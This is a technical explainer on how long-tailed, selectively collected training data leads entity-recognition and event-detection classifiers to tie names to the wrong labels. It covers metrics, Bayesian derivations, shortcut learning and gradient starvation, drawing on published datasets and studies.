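# How long-tailed training data leads text classifiers to link names with the wrong labels, and how to detect, measure and correct it

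## Entity recognition, event detection and uneven labels

Named entity recognition finds the names in a text and gives each a type, such as person, location or organisation. Programs that do this learn from hand-labelled sentences, and they can come to rely too heavily on the names themselves. In the sentence "Obama is located in far southwestern Fukui Prefecture", the words after the name show that it refers to a Japanese city. In *Context-aware Adversarial Training for Name Regularity Bias in Named Entity Recognition*, Ghaddar, Langlais and colleagues (2021) tested programs on a benchmark of such sentences, and the programs labelled this "Obama" as a person.

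One explanation for such errors is uneven training data. Most labelled collections have a long-tailed distribution, in which a few labels (the head classes) have many examples and many labels (the tail classes) have few. A model trained on such data may give a word the label it usually carried in training, even when the rest of the sentence points to a different one. *Uncovering Main Causalities for Long-tailed Information Extraction* (Nan, Zeng and colleagues, 2021) attributes poor results on tail classes to spurious correlations between entities and labels, which hold in the training data but fail when the name alone does not determine the label.

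### Three tasks of the same form

*Introduction to the CoNLL-2003 Shared Task*, by Tjong Kim Sang and De Meulder, illustrates entity recognition with the sentence "U.N. official Ekeus heads for Baghdad". A recogniser should label "U.N." as an organisation, "Ekeus" as a person and "Baghdad" as a location.

Event detection means finding the word that most clearly expresses an event, called the trigger, and assigning it an event type. In "Bill Gates founded Microsoft in 1975", an example from *MAVEN* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2020), the trigger is "founded" and the type is Found. Relation extraction means labeling the connection between two names. "Paris is in France", an example from Nan and colleagues, expresses an "is in" relation between Paris and France.

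In all three tasks, a classifier receives a sentence and a span of words within it (two spans for a relation) and picks a label from a fixed list. The list normally includes a label for "none of these", since most words are neither names nor triggers. The classifier can use both the span and its context as evidence, and the Obama error arises when the span outweighs the context.

### From a sentence to a score for each label

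A neural tagger begins with an encoder, a network such as BERT that its makers have already trained on a large body of unlabelled text. The encoder turns each word into a vector, a list of numbers that depends both on the word and on the rest of the sentence. A linear layer multiplies this vector by a matrix of learned weights and produces one score per label. These scores are the logits, written $z$, and the softmax function converts them into probabilities that add up to one:

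$$p(y) = \frac{e^{z_y}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

Suppose a tagger gives "Obama" logits of 3 for person, 1 for location and 0 for organisation. The probabilities are then about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, so the tagger outputs "person". During training, the cross-entropy loss is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability given to the correct label. Here the loss is 0.17 if the correct label is person and 2.17 if it is location. Training adjusts the weights step by step to reduce the average loss over all examples. Each example counts equally in that average, so a label with a thousand examples contributes 500 times as many terms as a label with two.

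*Event Detection with a Context-Aware Encoder and LoRA for Improved Performance* (Al Monsur, Bommisetty and Kim, 2026) uses this design for event detection, with "NA" as the label for words that are not triggers. Names can run over several words, so the labels in entity recognition also encode position, to mark where each name starts and stops.

### Four datasets

CoNLL-2003 is a collection of news text with four classes. Tjong Kim Sang and De Meulder count 7,140 locations, 6,600 persons, 6,321 organisations and 3,438 miscellaneous names in the English training set. The largest class is about twice the size of the smallest, which makes this the most even of the four datasets.

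OntoNotes 5.0, which the Linguistic Data Consortium distributes, mixes newswire with broadcasts, telephone calls and web text. Its documentation, *OntoNotes Release 5.0*, lists 18 entity types, 11 for names and 7 for values such as dates and sums of money. Countries and cities, including the city of Obama, are geopolitical entities, while "location" covers other places such as mountain ranges and bodies of water. Persons, organisations and geopolitical entities make up the majority of mentions, according to *Efficient Dependency-Guided Named Entity Recognition* (2018). In *Annotation Errors and NER*, Bernier-Colborne and Vajjala (2024) count 81,828 mentions in the training set. They also report how many mentions each of several types gained or lost when they corrected the labels, as a number and a percentage. These figures imply original counts of about 12,900 organisations and about 280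 laws, a ratio of 46 to one.

ACE 2005 is much smaller, with 5,349 labelled events in 599 documents. Wang and colleagues note that 20 of its 33 event types have fewer than 100 examples. Attack, Transport and Die account for 51.5% of the training events, according to *Joint Event Extraction via Structural Semantic Matching* (2023). In *Trigger-free Event Detection via Derangement Reading Comprehension*, Zhao and Yang (2022) report that the largest type has about 605.5 times as many examples as the smallest, which is consistent with roughly 1,200 examples of one and two of the other.

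MAVEN, which Wang and colleagues built from 4,480 Wikipedia articles, has 118,732 event mentions of 168 types. They kept the natural distribution so that the dataset would test models on a realistic long tail, and about 30 of the types have 100 examples or fewer. Counts for the most frequent types come from MAVEN-ERE, a later version that adds relations between events. In the processed copy used for *ECPO* (2026), the largest type is Causation, with 3,297 of 91,222 event records, and the top three types together hold about 10%. MAVEN's most frequent types are therefore far less dominant than those of ACE 2005, though its tail contains more types.

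The choice of articles probably explains part of this pattern. Almost a third of the MAVEN articles describe military conflicts and another tenth describe hurricanes, and Attack, Hostile_encounter and Catastrophe are among the five most frequent types in MAVEN-ERE. For someone who wants to find events in other text, such as business news, this is a selection bias, because the way the makers chose the articles made the data differ from that text.

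All these figures exclude "no event", the most common label in event detection. The MAVEN training set has 77,993 triggers and 323,992 other candidate words and phrases that a model must learn to reject.

### Three kinds of unevenness

The phrase "long-tailed data" can refer to three different things. Write $n(x,y)$ for the number of training examples in which the name or trigger $x$ carries the label $y$. Adding up over all names gives the frequency of a label, which is what the class counts above describe. Adding up over all labels gives the frequency of a name. Triggers are uneven in this second sense too: in the records used for *ECPO*, the 20 most common trigger words account for 12% of all events. The third quantity is the share of a name's examples that carry a particular label:

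$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{n(x,y)}{\sum_k n(x,k)}$$

A rare name can still appear mostly with one label, even if that label is the less common one overall. In their main example, Nan and colleagues found "Gardens" 13 times as a location and twice as an organisation in the OntoNotes training data. Yet the corrections by Bernier-Colborne and Vajjala imply that this training set has only about 1,500 locations, so organisations outnumber locations by more than eight to one. A model that simply preferred the more frequent label would lean towards organisation, so if a model labels a "Gardens" organisation as a location, overall label frequency cannot be the reason.

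In their event example, Nan and colleagues report that "killed" is labeled Life:Die in 511 training instances and SW:Quit, their label for shutting down a computer program, in 19. Die is also one of the three most common types in ACE 2005. Here, both the overall class counts and the label counts for "killed" favor Die, so we can't tell from a wrong prediction which of them caused it.

CoNLL-2003 is another reason to distinguish the three. Its classes are nearly even, but Ghaddar and colleagues found that recognisers trained on it also mislabel many names whose context is clear. The labels in the training set can't explain every such mistake either. The English training text dates from late August 1996, before Barack Obama held any public office, so a recogniser trained on it is unlikely to have learned from those labels that "Obama" is a person. It could have learned this from the much larger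 text used to train its encoder, or from the form of the word.

Classifiers are most at risk of this error when a frequent name has its rarer label, such as "Chinese" when it means the language rather than the nationality. In a table of names against labels, these examples fall in the minority cells. A minority cell can belong to a head class, one with many training examples, so counting the examples in each class will not find it.

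### Precision, recall and the three averages

For a given class, let TP be the number of spans that the system labels correctly, FP the number to which it wrongly gives that label, and FN the number it misses. Precision is the proportion of the system's answers that are right, and recall is the proportion of the true examples that it finds. F1 combines them:

$$P = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}, \qquad R = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

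In CoNLL-2003 an answer counts as correct only if both the type and the exact boundaries match.

Micro F1 pools true positives, false positives and false negatives over all classes and then calculates F1 once, so every example has the same weight. Macro F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for each class, so every class has the same weight, however small it is. Mean recall is the unweighted average of each class's recall.

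Micro and macro F1 differ clearly for a published OntoNotes tagger, Hugging Face's *tner/roberta-large-ontonotes5*. Its micro F1 is 90.9 and its macro F1 is 82.7, with an F1 of 95.6 on persons and 66.7 on laws. The test set has only about 40 laws among 11,257 mentions. If the tagger missed them all, its recall over all mentions would drop by less than 0.4 points, but its macro F1 would drop by 3.7. For this reason, Al Monsur and colleagues object to the custom of reporting only micro F1 in event detection. They found that models rank differently depending on which average is used.

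Small differences in macro F1 may be noise, because rare classes have few test examples. With 40 mentions of laws in the test set, a single mention changes recall on that class by 2.5 points. Mean recall ignores false positives. On the rarest OntoNotes types, one system that Nan and colleagues compared had a mean recall of 71.9 and another had 61.8, but their macro F1 scores were 68.8 and 69.3, because the first system applied the rare labels wrongly more often.

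None of these averages measures the Obama error separately. Macro F1 gives every label equal weight, but within each class it still counts mostly names with their usual label. If the test set contains few locations whose names usually have a different label, a recogniser can get nearly all of them wrong and still score well on locations.

### What low scores on tail classes can show

Nan and colleagues motivate their explanation with the scores of an earlier entity recogniser, which reached a macro F1 of 71.6 on head classes and 41.7 on tail classes. The gap was smaller in their own experiments, where the same model scored 84.3 on OntoNotes types with many training examples and 69.3 on those with few. On ATIS, a set of air travel queries, the scores were 92.9 and 65.4. The model did worse on the tail each time, but the size of the gap varied considerably between datasets.

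Spurious correlations could produce such a gap, but so could scarcity, since 280 laws give a model few examples of the many ways people refer to a law. Faulty labels could also contribute. Bernier-Colborne and Vajjala corrected the boundaries or type of about 8% of the mentions in OntoNotes, then trained and tested four models on the old and new versions. Overall F1 rose by only 1.0 to 1.6 points, but on works of art, a type with fewer than 1,000 training mentions, it rose by 10.7 to 17.7 points across the four models. Annotation errors therefore explain a sizeable part of the apparent weakness on works of art. Not all rare types benefited, and two of the models lost 4.8 and 7.7 points on events.

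A difference between head and tail scores is therefore weak evidence for the explanation Nan and colleagues prefer. A more telling comparison is within one label, between examples whose name usually has that label and examples whose name usually has another.

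## How uneven data links a name to the wrong label

The label counts for a name set a threshold: they determine how strongly the context must favour another label before a classifier that follows the counts will choose it. Bayes' rule gives the size of that threshold. Write $e$ for the name, $c$ for the context and $y$ for the label:

$$P(y\mid e,c)=\frac{P(y)\,P(e,c\mid y)}{P(e,c)}$$

Suppose that, among the examples of any one label, the name and the context vary independently. Then $P(e,c\mid y)$ equals $P(e\mid y)\,P(c\mid y)$, and taking logarithms gives

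$$\log P(y\mid e,c)=\log P(y)+\log P(e\mid y)+\log P(c\mid y)+\text{constant}$$

The constant is $-\log P(e,c)$. It is the same for every label, so it cancels when we compare two of them:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{LOC}\mid e,c)}{P(\text{ORG}\mid e,c)}=\underbrace{\log\frac{P(\text{LOC})}{P(\text{ORG})}}_{\text{class term}}+\underbrace{\log\frac{P(e\mid \text{LOC})}{P(e\mid \text{ORG})}}_{\text{name term}}+\underbrace{\log\frac{P(c\mid \text{LOC})}{P(c\mid \text{ORG})}}_{\text{context term}}$$

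The class term depends only on how common locations and organisations are overall. The name term compares the share of locations that have this name with the share of organisations that have it. Their sum is the log of $P(\text{LOC}\mid e)/P(\text{ORG}\mid e)$, and we can estimate this ratio by dividing the name's count as a location by its count as an organisation.

In a neural tagger, the difference between two logits is the log-odds on the left of this equation, so a tagger that fits its training data closely will reproduce odds of this kind. But it may not add up the evidence as the equation does, because an encoder such as BERT mixes the name and the context in a single vector.

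### "Gardens" and "Chinese"

The OntoNotes counts that Nan and colleagues give for "Gardens" are 13 as a location and 2 as an organisation, so the odds are 6.5 to 1 for location before the classifier considers the context. For organisation to become the more likely label, the context must be more than 6.5 times as common around organisations as around locations. If it is four times as common, location is still more likely, with a probability of 0.62. If it is ten times as common, organisation is more likely, with a probability of 0.61. With no useful context, the best guess is always "location", which is right 13 times in 15 and wrong for every organisation.

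Overall, though, organisations outnumber locations by about 8.5 to 1 in the version of the training set with 81,828 mentions. *Dependency-Aware Named Entity Recognition with Relative and Global Attentions* (2019) lists 24,163 organisations and 2,160 locations, or about 11 to 1, for a larger version that researchers also use.

With "Chinese", another of their examples, the class counts and the name's own counts favour the same label. Nan and colleagues count 568 training instances as a nationality (the OntoNotes class also covers religious and political groups) and 20 as a language. The larger version of the training set has 9,341 mentions of the nationality class and 355 of languages. If we split the odds for both names using the class totals from that version, we get:

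| Name | Labels compared | Class term | Name term | Odds from the two together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Gardens" | location : organisation | 1 : 11 | 73 : 1 | 6.5 : 1 |
| "Chinese" | nationality : language | 26 : 1 | 1.1 : 1 | 28 : 1 |

"Chinese" makes up about 6% of the mentions in each of its two classes, so the word barely favours either label. Nearly all of the 28 to 1 ratio comes from the rarity of languages as a class. For "Gardens", the name term has to outweigh the class term. Rebalancing the classes would remove the class term, which would help with "Chinese" but make the results for "Gardens" worse.

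These splits are approximate because the name counts may come from the smaller version, where the name term for "Gardens" would be about 55 to 1. They also depend on how the annotators defined the classes. Countries and cities have a separate class, with 21,938 mentions in the larger version. Merging it with locations would give 24,098 location mentions, almost exactly as many as for organisations.

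The count of 13 to 2 is uncertain. An exact 95% confidence interval for a share of 13 in 15 runs from about 60% to 98%, which means odds between 1.5 to 1 and nearly 60 to 1. Some of the 13 may also be labeling mistakes. When Bernier-Colborne and Vajjala corrected OntoNotes, they moved some names of streets and parks from "location" to "facility", the class for buildings and other built places. Such names can include the word "Gardens".

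### How selection changes the odds

Suppose someone collects a dataset from a larger body of text, and write $S=1$ for an example that ends up in it. The mix of names and labels in the dataset is then

$$P(e,y\mid S=1)=\frac{P(S=1\mid e,y)\,P(e,y)}{P(S=1)}$$

For a given name, the odds between two labels in the dataset equal the odds in the original text multiplied by the ratio of the rates at which examples of each label were selected. Suppose the original text contains 1,000 examples of each meaning of "Jordan" and "Chester", which can each refer to a person or a place. A collector who relies heavily on basketball reports keeps 400 of the examples in which "Jordan" is a person, and 100 from each of the other three combinations of name and meaning.

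| Name | Person, all text | Place, all text | Person, kept | Place, kept | Split in the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Jordan" | 1,000 | 1,000 | 400 | 100 | 80 : 20 |
| "Chester" | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 50 : 50 |

In the original text, each name refers to a person as often as to a place. In the dataset, "Jordan" refers to a person four times out of five, because the selection rate was 0.4 for persons and 0.1 for places. The classes have also become uneven, with 500 persons and 200 places.

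Uneven selection links a particular name to a label only when the selection rate depends on the combination of name and label. If the collector had kept 400 persons and 100 places for each name, the classes would be uneven, but "Jordan" would be no more typical of persons than "Chester", because both names would split 80 to 20. If the collector had kept 400 examples of each meaning of "Jordan", the name would be more frequent, but its split would still be even.

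If the selection rates are known, weighting each kept example by the inverse of its rate corrects the skew. In this example, the weights are 2.5 for "Jordan" the person and 10 for everything else, which restores 1,000 in each cell. In practice, dataset makers choose sources, dates and topics, and no one records a rate for each combination of name and label.

The choice of source alone can greatly change the odds of one label against another. *Generalisation in Named Entity Recognition* (2017) counts OntoNotes mentions by genre, with countries and cities included as locations. The newswire has 22,449 organisations and 16,966 locations, while the telephone conversations have 116 organisations and 569 locations. The odds of organisation against location are about 6.5 times higher in the newswire, a shift as large as the advantage that "Gardens" gives to location.

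Which classes are rare also depends on the source, even when datasets use the same labels. In the larger OntoNotes training set, persons outnumber laws by 48 to 1. *What do Speech Foundation Models Learn?* (2025) reports 272 persons and 250 laws in the training portion of VoxPopuli, a collection of speeches from the European Parliament.

### Sports scores in CoNLL-2003

The selection of texts for CoNLL-2003 links particular names to the organisation label. The dataset consists of Reuters news from 1996 and 1997, much of it about sport. In *Interpretability Analysis for Named Entity Recognition to Understand System Predictions*, Agarwal, Yang and colleagues (2020) searched several datasets for sports scores, lines in which a number follows each of two names. These lines contain 25.89% of the organisations in the CoNLL-2003 training set and 32.37% of those in the test set. The researchers found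 no such lines in MUC-6, an older news collection, or in their Wikipedia data.

The concentration is even stronger at the level of whole documents. *Do CoNLL-2003 Named Entity Taggers Still Work Well in 2023?* (2022) reports that 71 of the 231 test articles list sports results, and that these articles contain 52.5% of the organisations and 55% of the persons.

Sports reports often refer to a team by the name of its city, so a city name in the CoNLL-2003 dataset is often labelled as an organisation. Agarwal and colleagues asked people to label 200 words without any context. A simple classifier that had learned from the CoNLL-2003 labels, and also saw only the word, was right on 146 of them. People were right on 116 of those 146. Agarwal and colleagues attribute the other 30 to patterns in the dataset that people could not know about. For example, a person who sees "Philadelphia" alone will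 choose "location", while the usual label in the data is "organisation". People were right on 16 of the 54 words that the classifier got wrong, including city names that did mean the city. All 200 words came from sentences in which a model that saw only the context had failed, so these proportions do not hold for the dataset as a whole.

The annotation rules add to the skew. *CoNLL#* (2024) explains that, under the original guidelines, a local team named after a place is an organisation, but a national team named after a country is a location. "Japan" is therefore labelled a location even when it refers to a football team. *CleanCoNLL* (2023), a corrected version of the dataset, changes such labels to organisation, which changes the label counts for every country whose national team is mentioned in the dataset.

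In fixture-list lines such as "MINNESOTA AT MILWAUKEE", the annotators labelled the visiting team as an organisation and the home team as a location. *CrossWeigh* (2019) found only one exception in more than 100 such cases. How often a city's name is labelled as an organisation or a location therefore depends partly on whether its team was playing at home or away on the days the articles came from.

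City names also show where the independence assumption in the derivation fails. Many organisations in CoNLL-2003 are companies, so a business context is generally good evidence for "organisation". The name "Philadelphia" is also evidence for "organisation", because the city's team shares it. A classifier that adds the two pieces of evidence will lean towards "organisation" when a business report mentions the city, although the team rarely appears in business reports. The exact formula replaces $P(c\mid y)$ with $P(c\mid e,y)$, the probability of the context for this name with this label. Estimating it requires examples of each name with each label in many contexts, which the data lacks for a minority cell.

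### Selection and gender pronouns

Selection can also create an association between two things that are unrelated in the world. We want a model to learn $P(Y\mid X)$, the distribution of labels given the text, but it can only learn $P(Y\mid X,S=1)$, the same distribution among selected examples. *Selection Bias Induced Spurious Correlations in Large Language Models* (McMilin, 2022) looked for this effect in the encoders BERT and RoBERTa.

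Her main example is Wikipedia biographies. The year in which someone lived and their gender both affected their access to resources, and people without such access rarely became notable enough for a biography. Among people who have a biography, the share of men is therefore larger in earlier years, even though the year does not determine a person's gender. Statisticians call this collider bias, because it comes from selecting on a common effect of two causes. The arithmetic is the same as for "Jordan", with the year in place of the name and gender in place of the label.

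McMilin tested for this by giving the models short sentences with a blank for the pronoun, such as one saying that someone was a teenager in 1953. She varied the year from 1801 to 2011 and added up the probabilities each model gave to female words and to male words. The probability of female words rose with the year, with a correlation above 0.75 in both models. When she replaced the year with a country and ordered the countries by a gender equality ranking, the pattern was similar but apparently weaker.

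She used the names of Reddit forums, ordered by their share of female commenters, in a third set of sentences. RoBERTa's training data, unlike BERT's, included web pages that Reddit users had linked to. The relation between forum and gender was five to ten times weaker in BERT, as expected if the models learned it from selected data.

The results fit the selection explanation but do not establish it. McMilin assumed the causal structure and did not measure who was left out of the data. RoBERTa's training data also differed from BERT's in other ways, and she acknowledges that many forum names are not gender-neutral. Her experiments concern pronouns and dates, so they support the general mechanism but not any particular link between a name and an entity type.

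A theoretical point in her paper applies more directly. If selection depends on the label even after we account for the text, we cannot determine $P(Y\mid X)$ from the collected data without further assumptions or outside data. The same is true of a table of names and labels, where an 80 to 20 split looks the same whether it comes from how the examples were selected or from how often the labels actually occur with the name.

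### Coincidence in small classes

Small numbers can produce a misleading link without any bias in collection. Hackstein and Bender (2025), in *Imbalanced Classification through the Lens of Spurious Correlations*, consider a feature that is present in half of all examples and has nothing to do with the class. For a minority class with $n$ examples, the chance that all of them have the feature is $2^{-n}$, and the chance that none has it is also $2^{-n}$. The feature therefore takes the same value throughout the class with probability

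$$2\cdot 2^{-n}=2^{1-n}$$

With $n=5$, this probability is 1 in 16, so among 10,000 irrelevant features we should expect about 625 to match all five examples. With $n=20$, it is 1 in 524,288, and the expected number falls to 0.02. A classifier can therefore find hundreds of meaningless patterns in a class with five examples, but almost none of this kind in a class with 20.

The majority class can expose such a coincidence. Among 50 majority examples, about 25 will also have the feature, which shows that it does not separate the classes. Hackstein and Bender point out that this check fails when the feature is very rare in the majority class, as with a copyright tag that appears on a few photographs.

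They also ran an experiment on images of tissue from different hospitals. They kept the minority class at 100 images and made one hospital feature appear in 90% of the minority class and 10% of the majority class. Accuracy, averaged over the four combinations of class and hospital, was lowest when the classes were equal in size. It rose as they added majority images, then fell when the majority class was 30 times as large as the minority. This supports the idea that majority examples help up to a point. But they built the correlation into the data, so the experiment does not test how often one arises by chance, and it involved no text.

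Names are harder than the even-odds feature because most names are absent from almost every example. A name that occurs only once in the training data perfectly predicts its label there. Suppose a name actually refers to a person half the time and a place half the time, and that it occurs $m$ times in the training data. All $m$ examples carry the same label with probability $2^{1-m}$, which is 1 for a single example, 1/2 for two and 1/4 for three. Adding thousands of examples of other names does not correct this, because those examples do not contain the name.

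If the true split is uneven, the rarer label can take more examples to appear. For a name like "Gardens", with 13 uses as a location for every 2 as an organisation, there is about a 49% chance that a sample of five examples would contain only locations, and so no evidence that the name can be an organisation.

Names with so few examples are common. In the VoxPopuli training portion, the 272 mentions of persons cover 201 distinct names, so at least 130 names occur exactly once. Names of countries and cities repeat far more often, with 1,641 mentions of 162 names. Misleading links from a single example are therefore a greater risk for persons, while countries and cities have enough examples for selection to show up as a stable skew.

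*CrossWeigh* describes an error traced to one mislabelled training sentence. In "Hapoel Haifa 3 Maccabi Tel Aviv 1", the annotators did not mark the whole of "Maccabi Tel Aviv" as an organisation. A tagger trained on this sentence got the same name wrong in a test sentence, even though the data contained many other match scores in the same form. The CrossWeigh method detects probable label mistakes and gives the sentences containing them less weight in training. After it reduced the weight of this sentence, the tagger labelled the name correctly in all five runs.

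Collecting more data of the same kind reduces chance correlations between names and labels, but not those caused by how examples were selected. *Competency Problems* (2021) models data collection as a process in which human biases cause the collector to reject some examples more often than others. It proves that any such bias, however small, makes a statistically significant correlation increasingly likely as the dataset grows. For example, if selection turns an even split between two labels into 52 to 48, the deviation in 100 examples is 0.4 standard errors, which is too small to notice. In 10,000 examples it is 4 standard errors, which both a statistical test and a classifier can detect.

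### Skew that random sampling would keep

A randomly sampled dataset would have the same proportions as the original text, which are already uneven. English news probably uses "Chinese" for the nationality much more often than for the language, so a classifier trained on a random sample of news would still link the word to the nationality.

The largest imbalance in entity recognition comes from the task itself. Nemoto, Kitada and Iyatomi calculate in *Majority or Minority* (2024) that 88.34% of the words in OntoNotes and 82.17% of those in CoNLL-2003 belong to no name. Most words in ordinary sentences are not part of names, so a more balanced choice of articles would not bring these figures close to that of an entity class.

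Fine-grained label schemes also create long tails. *Multilingual hierarchical classification of job advertisements for job vacancy statistics* (2024) describes a dataset with 2,911 occupation classes. Almost a third have fewer than 10 examples, and only about 250 have more than 100. Because some jobs are rarer than others, dividing them more narrowly leaves more classes with only a handful of advertisements.

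Coverage of entities is similarly uneven. *TailNLG* (2026) counts the statements about each entity in Wikidata, the database that accompanies Wikipedia. A few entities, such as London and Google, have a great many statements, while the vast majority have few. These counts are weaker evidence about the world because volunteers decide what to enter in Wikidata, and McMilin's argument about who gets a biography applies to their choices too.

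Whether a skew counts as selection bias therefore depends on the text the classifier will be used on. The CoNLL-2003 counts for "Philadelphia" suit a program that processes sports pages but are biased for one that processes business news.

### Does selection bias cause the long tail?

Nan and colleagues say that selection bias in the datasets causes the long tail, and that the long tail causes the false links between names and labels. The first claim is partly right. Laws are rare in OntoNotes and common in parliamentary speech, so the choice of source affects which classes end up in the tail. But random sampling would also leave a long tail. Nan and colleagues count classes only in the finished datasets and don't compare them with an unselected sample, so we can't tell how much of the tail comes from how the data was collected and how much from how people write.

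The second claim holds for "Chinese", where almost all of the bias towards the nationality label arises because languages are a rare class. It fails for "Gardens" and for the city names in CoNLL-2003, whose links come from how their own examples are divided among the labels, not from the class counts.

It is unclear why 13 of the 15 mentions of "Gardens" are locations. If the word were a location half the time, a split at least this uneven in favour of location would occur in about 0.4% of samples of 15. Coincidence is still possible, because Nan and colleagues picked this word from among thousands as an illustration, and several of the 13 mentions may come from the same article. The split could plausibly reflect either how they chose the word or how it is ordinarily used. To tell which, one would need to count how often "Gardens" is a location in a random sample of the text the classifier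 will label.

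## Why training favours the name over the context

The 15 mentions of "Gardens" in the OntoNotes training data fit more than one rule. A tagger could label "Gardens" a location by default and memorise the two sentences in which it is an organisation. It could instead use the surrounding words and memorise only the mentions they leave unclear. Both rules can get all 15 right, so accuracy on the training data does not determine which one the tagger learns.

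Whether a classifier relies on the name or the context depends on gradient descent, which adjusts the weights step by step to reduce the loss. A name is easy to detect in the input, and using it lowers the loss on most examples early in training. Those examples then have little further effect on the weights. The model can memorise or ignore the few examples where the name suggests the wrong label.

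### Predictivity and availability

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two properties of a feature. Predictivity is how reliably the feature indicates the label in the training data, and availability is how easily a model can extract the feature from the input. A name's predictivity comes from its label counts. Its availability probably comes from its position, exactly where the tagger has to assign a label, and its nearly constant spelling. The evidence in the context, by contrast, may be a verb, a job title or a phrase several words away.

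Hermann and colleagues tested the two properties on artificial data. They built each input from two hidden numbers and chose how often the sign of each number matched the label. They made one number more available by scaling it up in the input, then compared the trained networks with the statistically optimal classifier. When the signs of both numbers matched the label 90% of the time, the networks relied more on the more available number. With enough scaling, they relied more on it even when it was less predictive than the other. This bias towards the more available number was larger in deeper networks.

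A proof for wide two-layer networks gives the exchange rate. Write $a$ for a feature's availability and $\mu$ for the distance of each class average from zero, in standard deviations. The more available feature, numbered 1, has the greater influence when

$$a_1\mu_1 > a_2\mu_2$$

A predictivity of 0.90 corresponds to $\mu=1.28$ and one of 0.85 to $\mu=1.04$. The model therefore favours the less predictive feature once it is about 1.24 times as available as the other. The proof relies on several approximations and gives no such bias for linear networks, which have no nonlinear step between layers.

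Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, show that frequency can favour a feature even in a linear network. They assume that the examples form clusters, and that most examples belong to clusters that share the shortcut feature. The error along each direction in the data shrinks as $e^{-\eta\lambda t}$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $t$ is time. The rate $\lambda$ is higher for directions that point towards large clusters, so the network learns those first. They also keep more weight after training. In the simplest case, the size of the weight is

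$$w=\frac{\pi m}{v+\pi m^2}$$

where $\pi$ is the cluster's share of the examples, $m$ is the distance of its centre from zero and $v$ is the average variance within clusters. With $m=1$ and $v=1$, a cluster with 45% of the examples gets a weight of 0.31 and one with 5% gets 0.05. If $v$ were zero, both weights would be 1. Hermann and colleagues assumed very little variance in their proof and varied the scale of a feature, not the number of examples that have it, so the two results are compatible.

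Both groups ran their experiments on artificial data and images. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) cites a similar result for language models by Lovering and colleagues from 2021. They could predict a feature's influence on a model's decisions from how easily the feature could be extracted after pretraining and how much evidence the later training data gave for it.

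### How the gradient fades

The cross-entropy loss explains why examples that the name already fits stop contributing. Its gradient with respect to the logit of label $k$ is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k}=p_k-\mathbf{1}[k=y]$$

where the last term is 1 for the correct label and 0 for the others. As the probability of the correct label approaches 1, the gradient approaches zero.

"Chinese" has 568 training mentions as a nationality and 20 as a language. If a classifier sees only the name and chooses between these two labels, it starts with a probability of 0.5 for each, so every mention pulls towards its own label with a strength of 0.5. The total pull is 284 towards nationality and 10 towards language. Training raises the probability of nationality until the two totals are equal, which happens at 568/588, or 0.966. At that point, each nationality mention pulls with a strength of 0.034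 and each language mention with a strength of 0.966, so both totals are 19.3.

The gradient from the nationality mentions has now fallen to 7% of its starting value. If the classifier could also see the context, it would have to learn any clues in those 568 sentences from the gradient that remains.

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" for this effect. It describes a class in which every example has one feature, only some also have a second, and neither feature occurs in the other class. Although the second feature is enough to identify the class, a network trained on this data does not confidently classify an example that has only that feature.

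*Gradient Starvation* (2020) shows that a small change in the data can make a network ignore a feature it would otherwise use. In its main example, a network separates two classes of points in a plane. When the classes overlap slightly along the horizontal axis, the network uses both coordinates. A small shift that leaves a narrow gap between the classes makes the network ignore the vertical coordinate. Longer training, a different optimiser and several standard forms of regularisation did not change this. The paper also proves, for a simplified network with two linked features, that strengthening the stronger feature reduces the trained network's response to the weaker one.

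The effect does no harm as long as names keep their usual labels, and *Gradient Starvation* notes that it can even prevent overfitting. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves for a regression model that using a spurious feature can reduce the error on test data from the same source as the training data. Relying on names may therefore improve a classifier's score on an ordinary test set.

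For exceptions, by contrast, the gradient stays large. In *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025) scored training examples by the distance between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer, which is the length of the gradient vector above. In all five datasets they compared, including CivilComments (online comments labelled for toxicity), this score was better than chance at identifying the examples that contradict the shortcut.

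### Frequent words in language-understanding models

Du, Manjunatha and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Interpreting and Mitigating Shortcut Learning Behavior of NLU Models*, studied models that judge pairs of texts. In the MNLI dataset, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In FEVER, it decides whether a piece of evidence supports a claim. They ranked the words in the training data by local mutual information:

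$$\text{LMI}(w,y)=p(w,y)\,\log\frac{p(y\mid w)}{p(y)}$$

A word ranks highly for a label if it occurs with the label often, and more often than the label's overall frequency would predict. The top 5% is mostly function words, numbers, punctuation and negations such as "not".

Du and colleagues then estimated how much each word contributed to BERT's predictions. The word that contributed most came from the top 5% in 25.3% of MNLI's training examples and 10.8% of FEVER's. These shares are hard to interpret without knowing how often a randomly chosen word would come from the top 5%, because that group includes some of the most common words in English.

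In a clearer test, they added an unusual quotation mark to 10% of the MNLI training examples in which one sentence follows from the other, and trained DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. When they added the mark to every example in a test set, the model answered "follows" every time, so it got every example of the other two labels wrong. Yet its accuracy on the ordinary test data was 82.0%, compared with 82.4% for a model trained without the mark. A name that occurs with only one label in training is a similar cue, because it is easy to detect and has no exceptions.

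Du and colleagues also report that models learn shortcut examples first, within one pass through the data. Their method partly produces this result, because it gives an example a higher shortcut score if the model relies on the same words after the first pass as at the end of training.

### Exceptions: ignored, then memorised

Tänzer, Ruder and Rei (2021), in *Memorisation versus Generalisation in Pre-trained Language Models*, trained BERT on CoNLL-2003 with up to half of the labels scrambled. Its scores rose quickly and then stayed level for several passes through the data. During this plateau, BERT mostly predicted the original labels for the words whose labels had been scrambled. It memorised the scrambled labels only later, and its score on held-out data then fell. With 30% of the labels scrambled, the held-out score on the plateau was only 0.9% lower than with clean labels.

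This makes BERT robust to annotation mistakes, but a correct example in a minority cell also contradicts what the model has learned about the name. Tänzer and colleagues list the words that BERT most often learned and then forgot. The first is "The", labelled as a location in a report of a cricket match between England and Pakistan. They treat the label as a mismatch, but the word is probably the start of "The Oval", the London ground. If so, BERT had trouble with a very common word that carried a rare but correct label.

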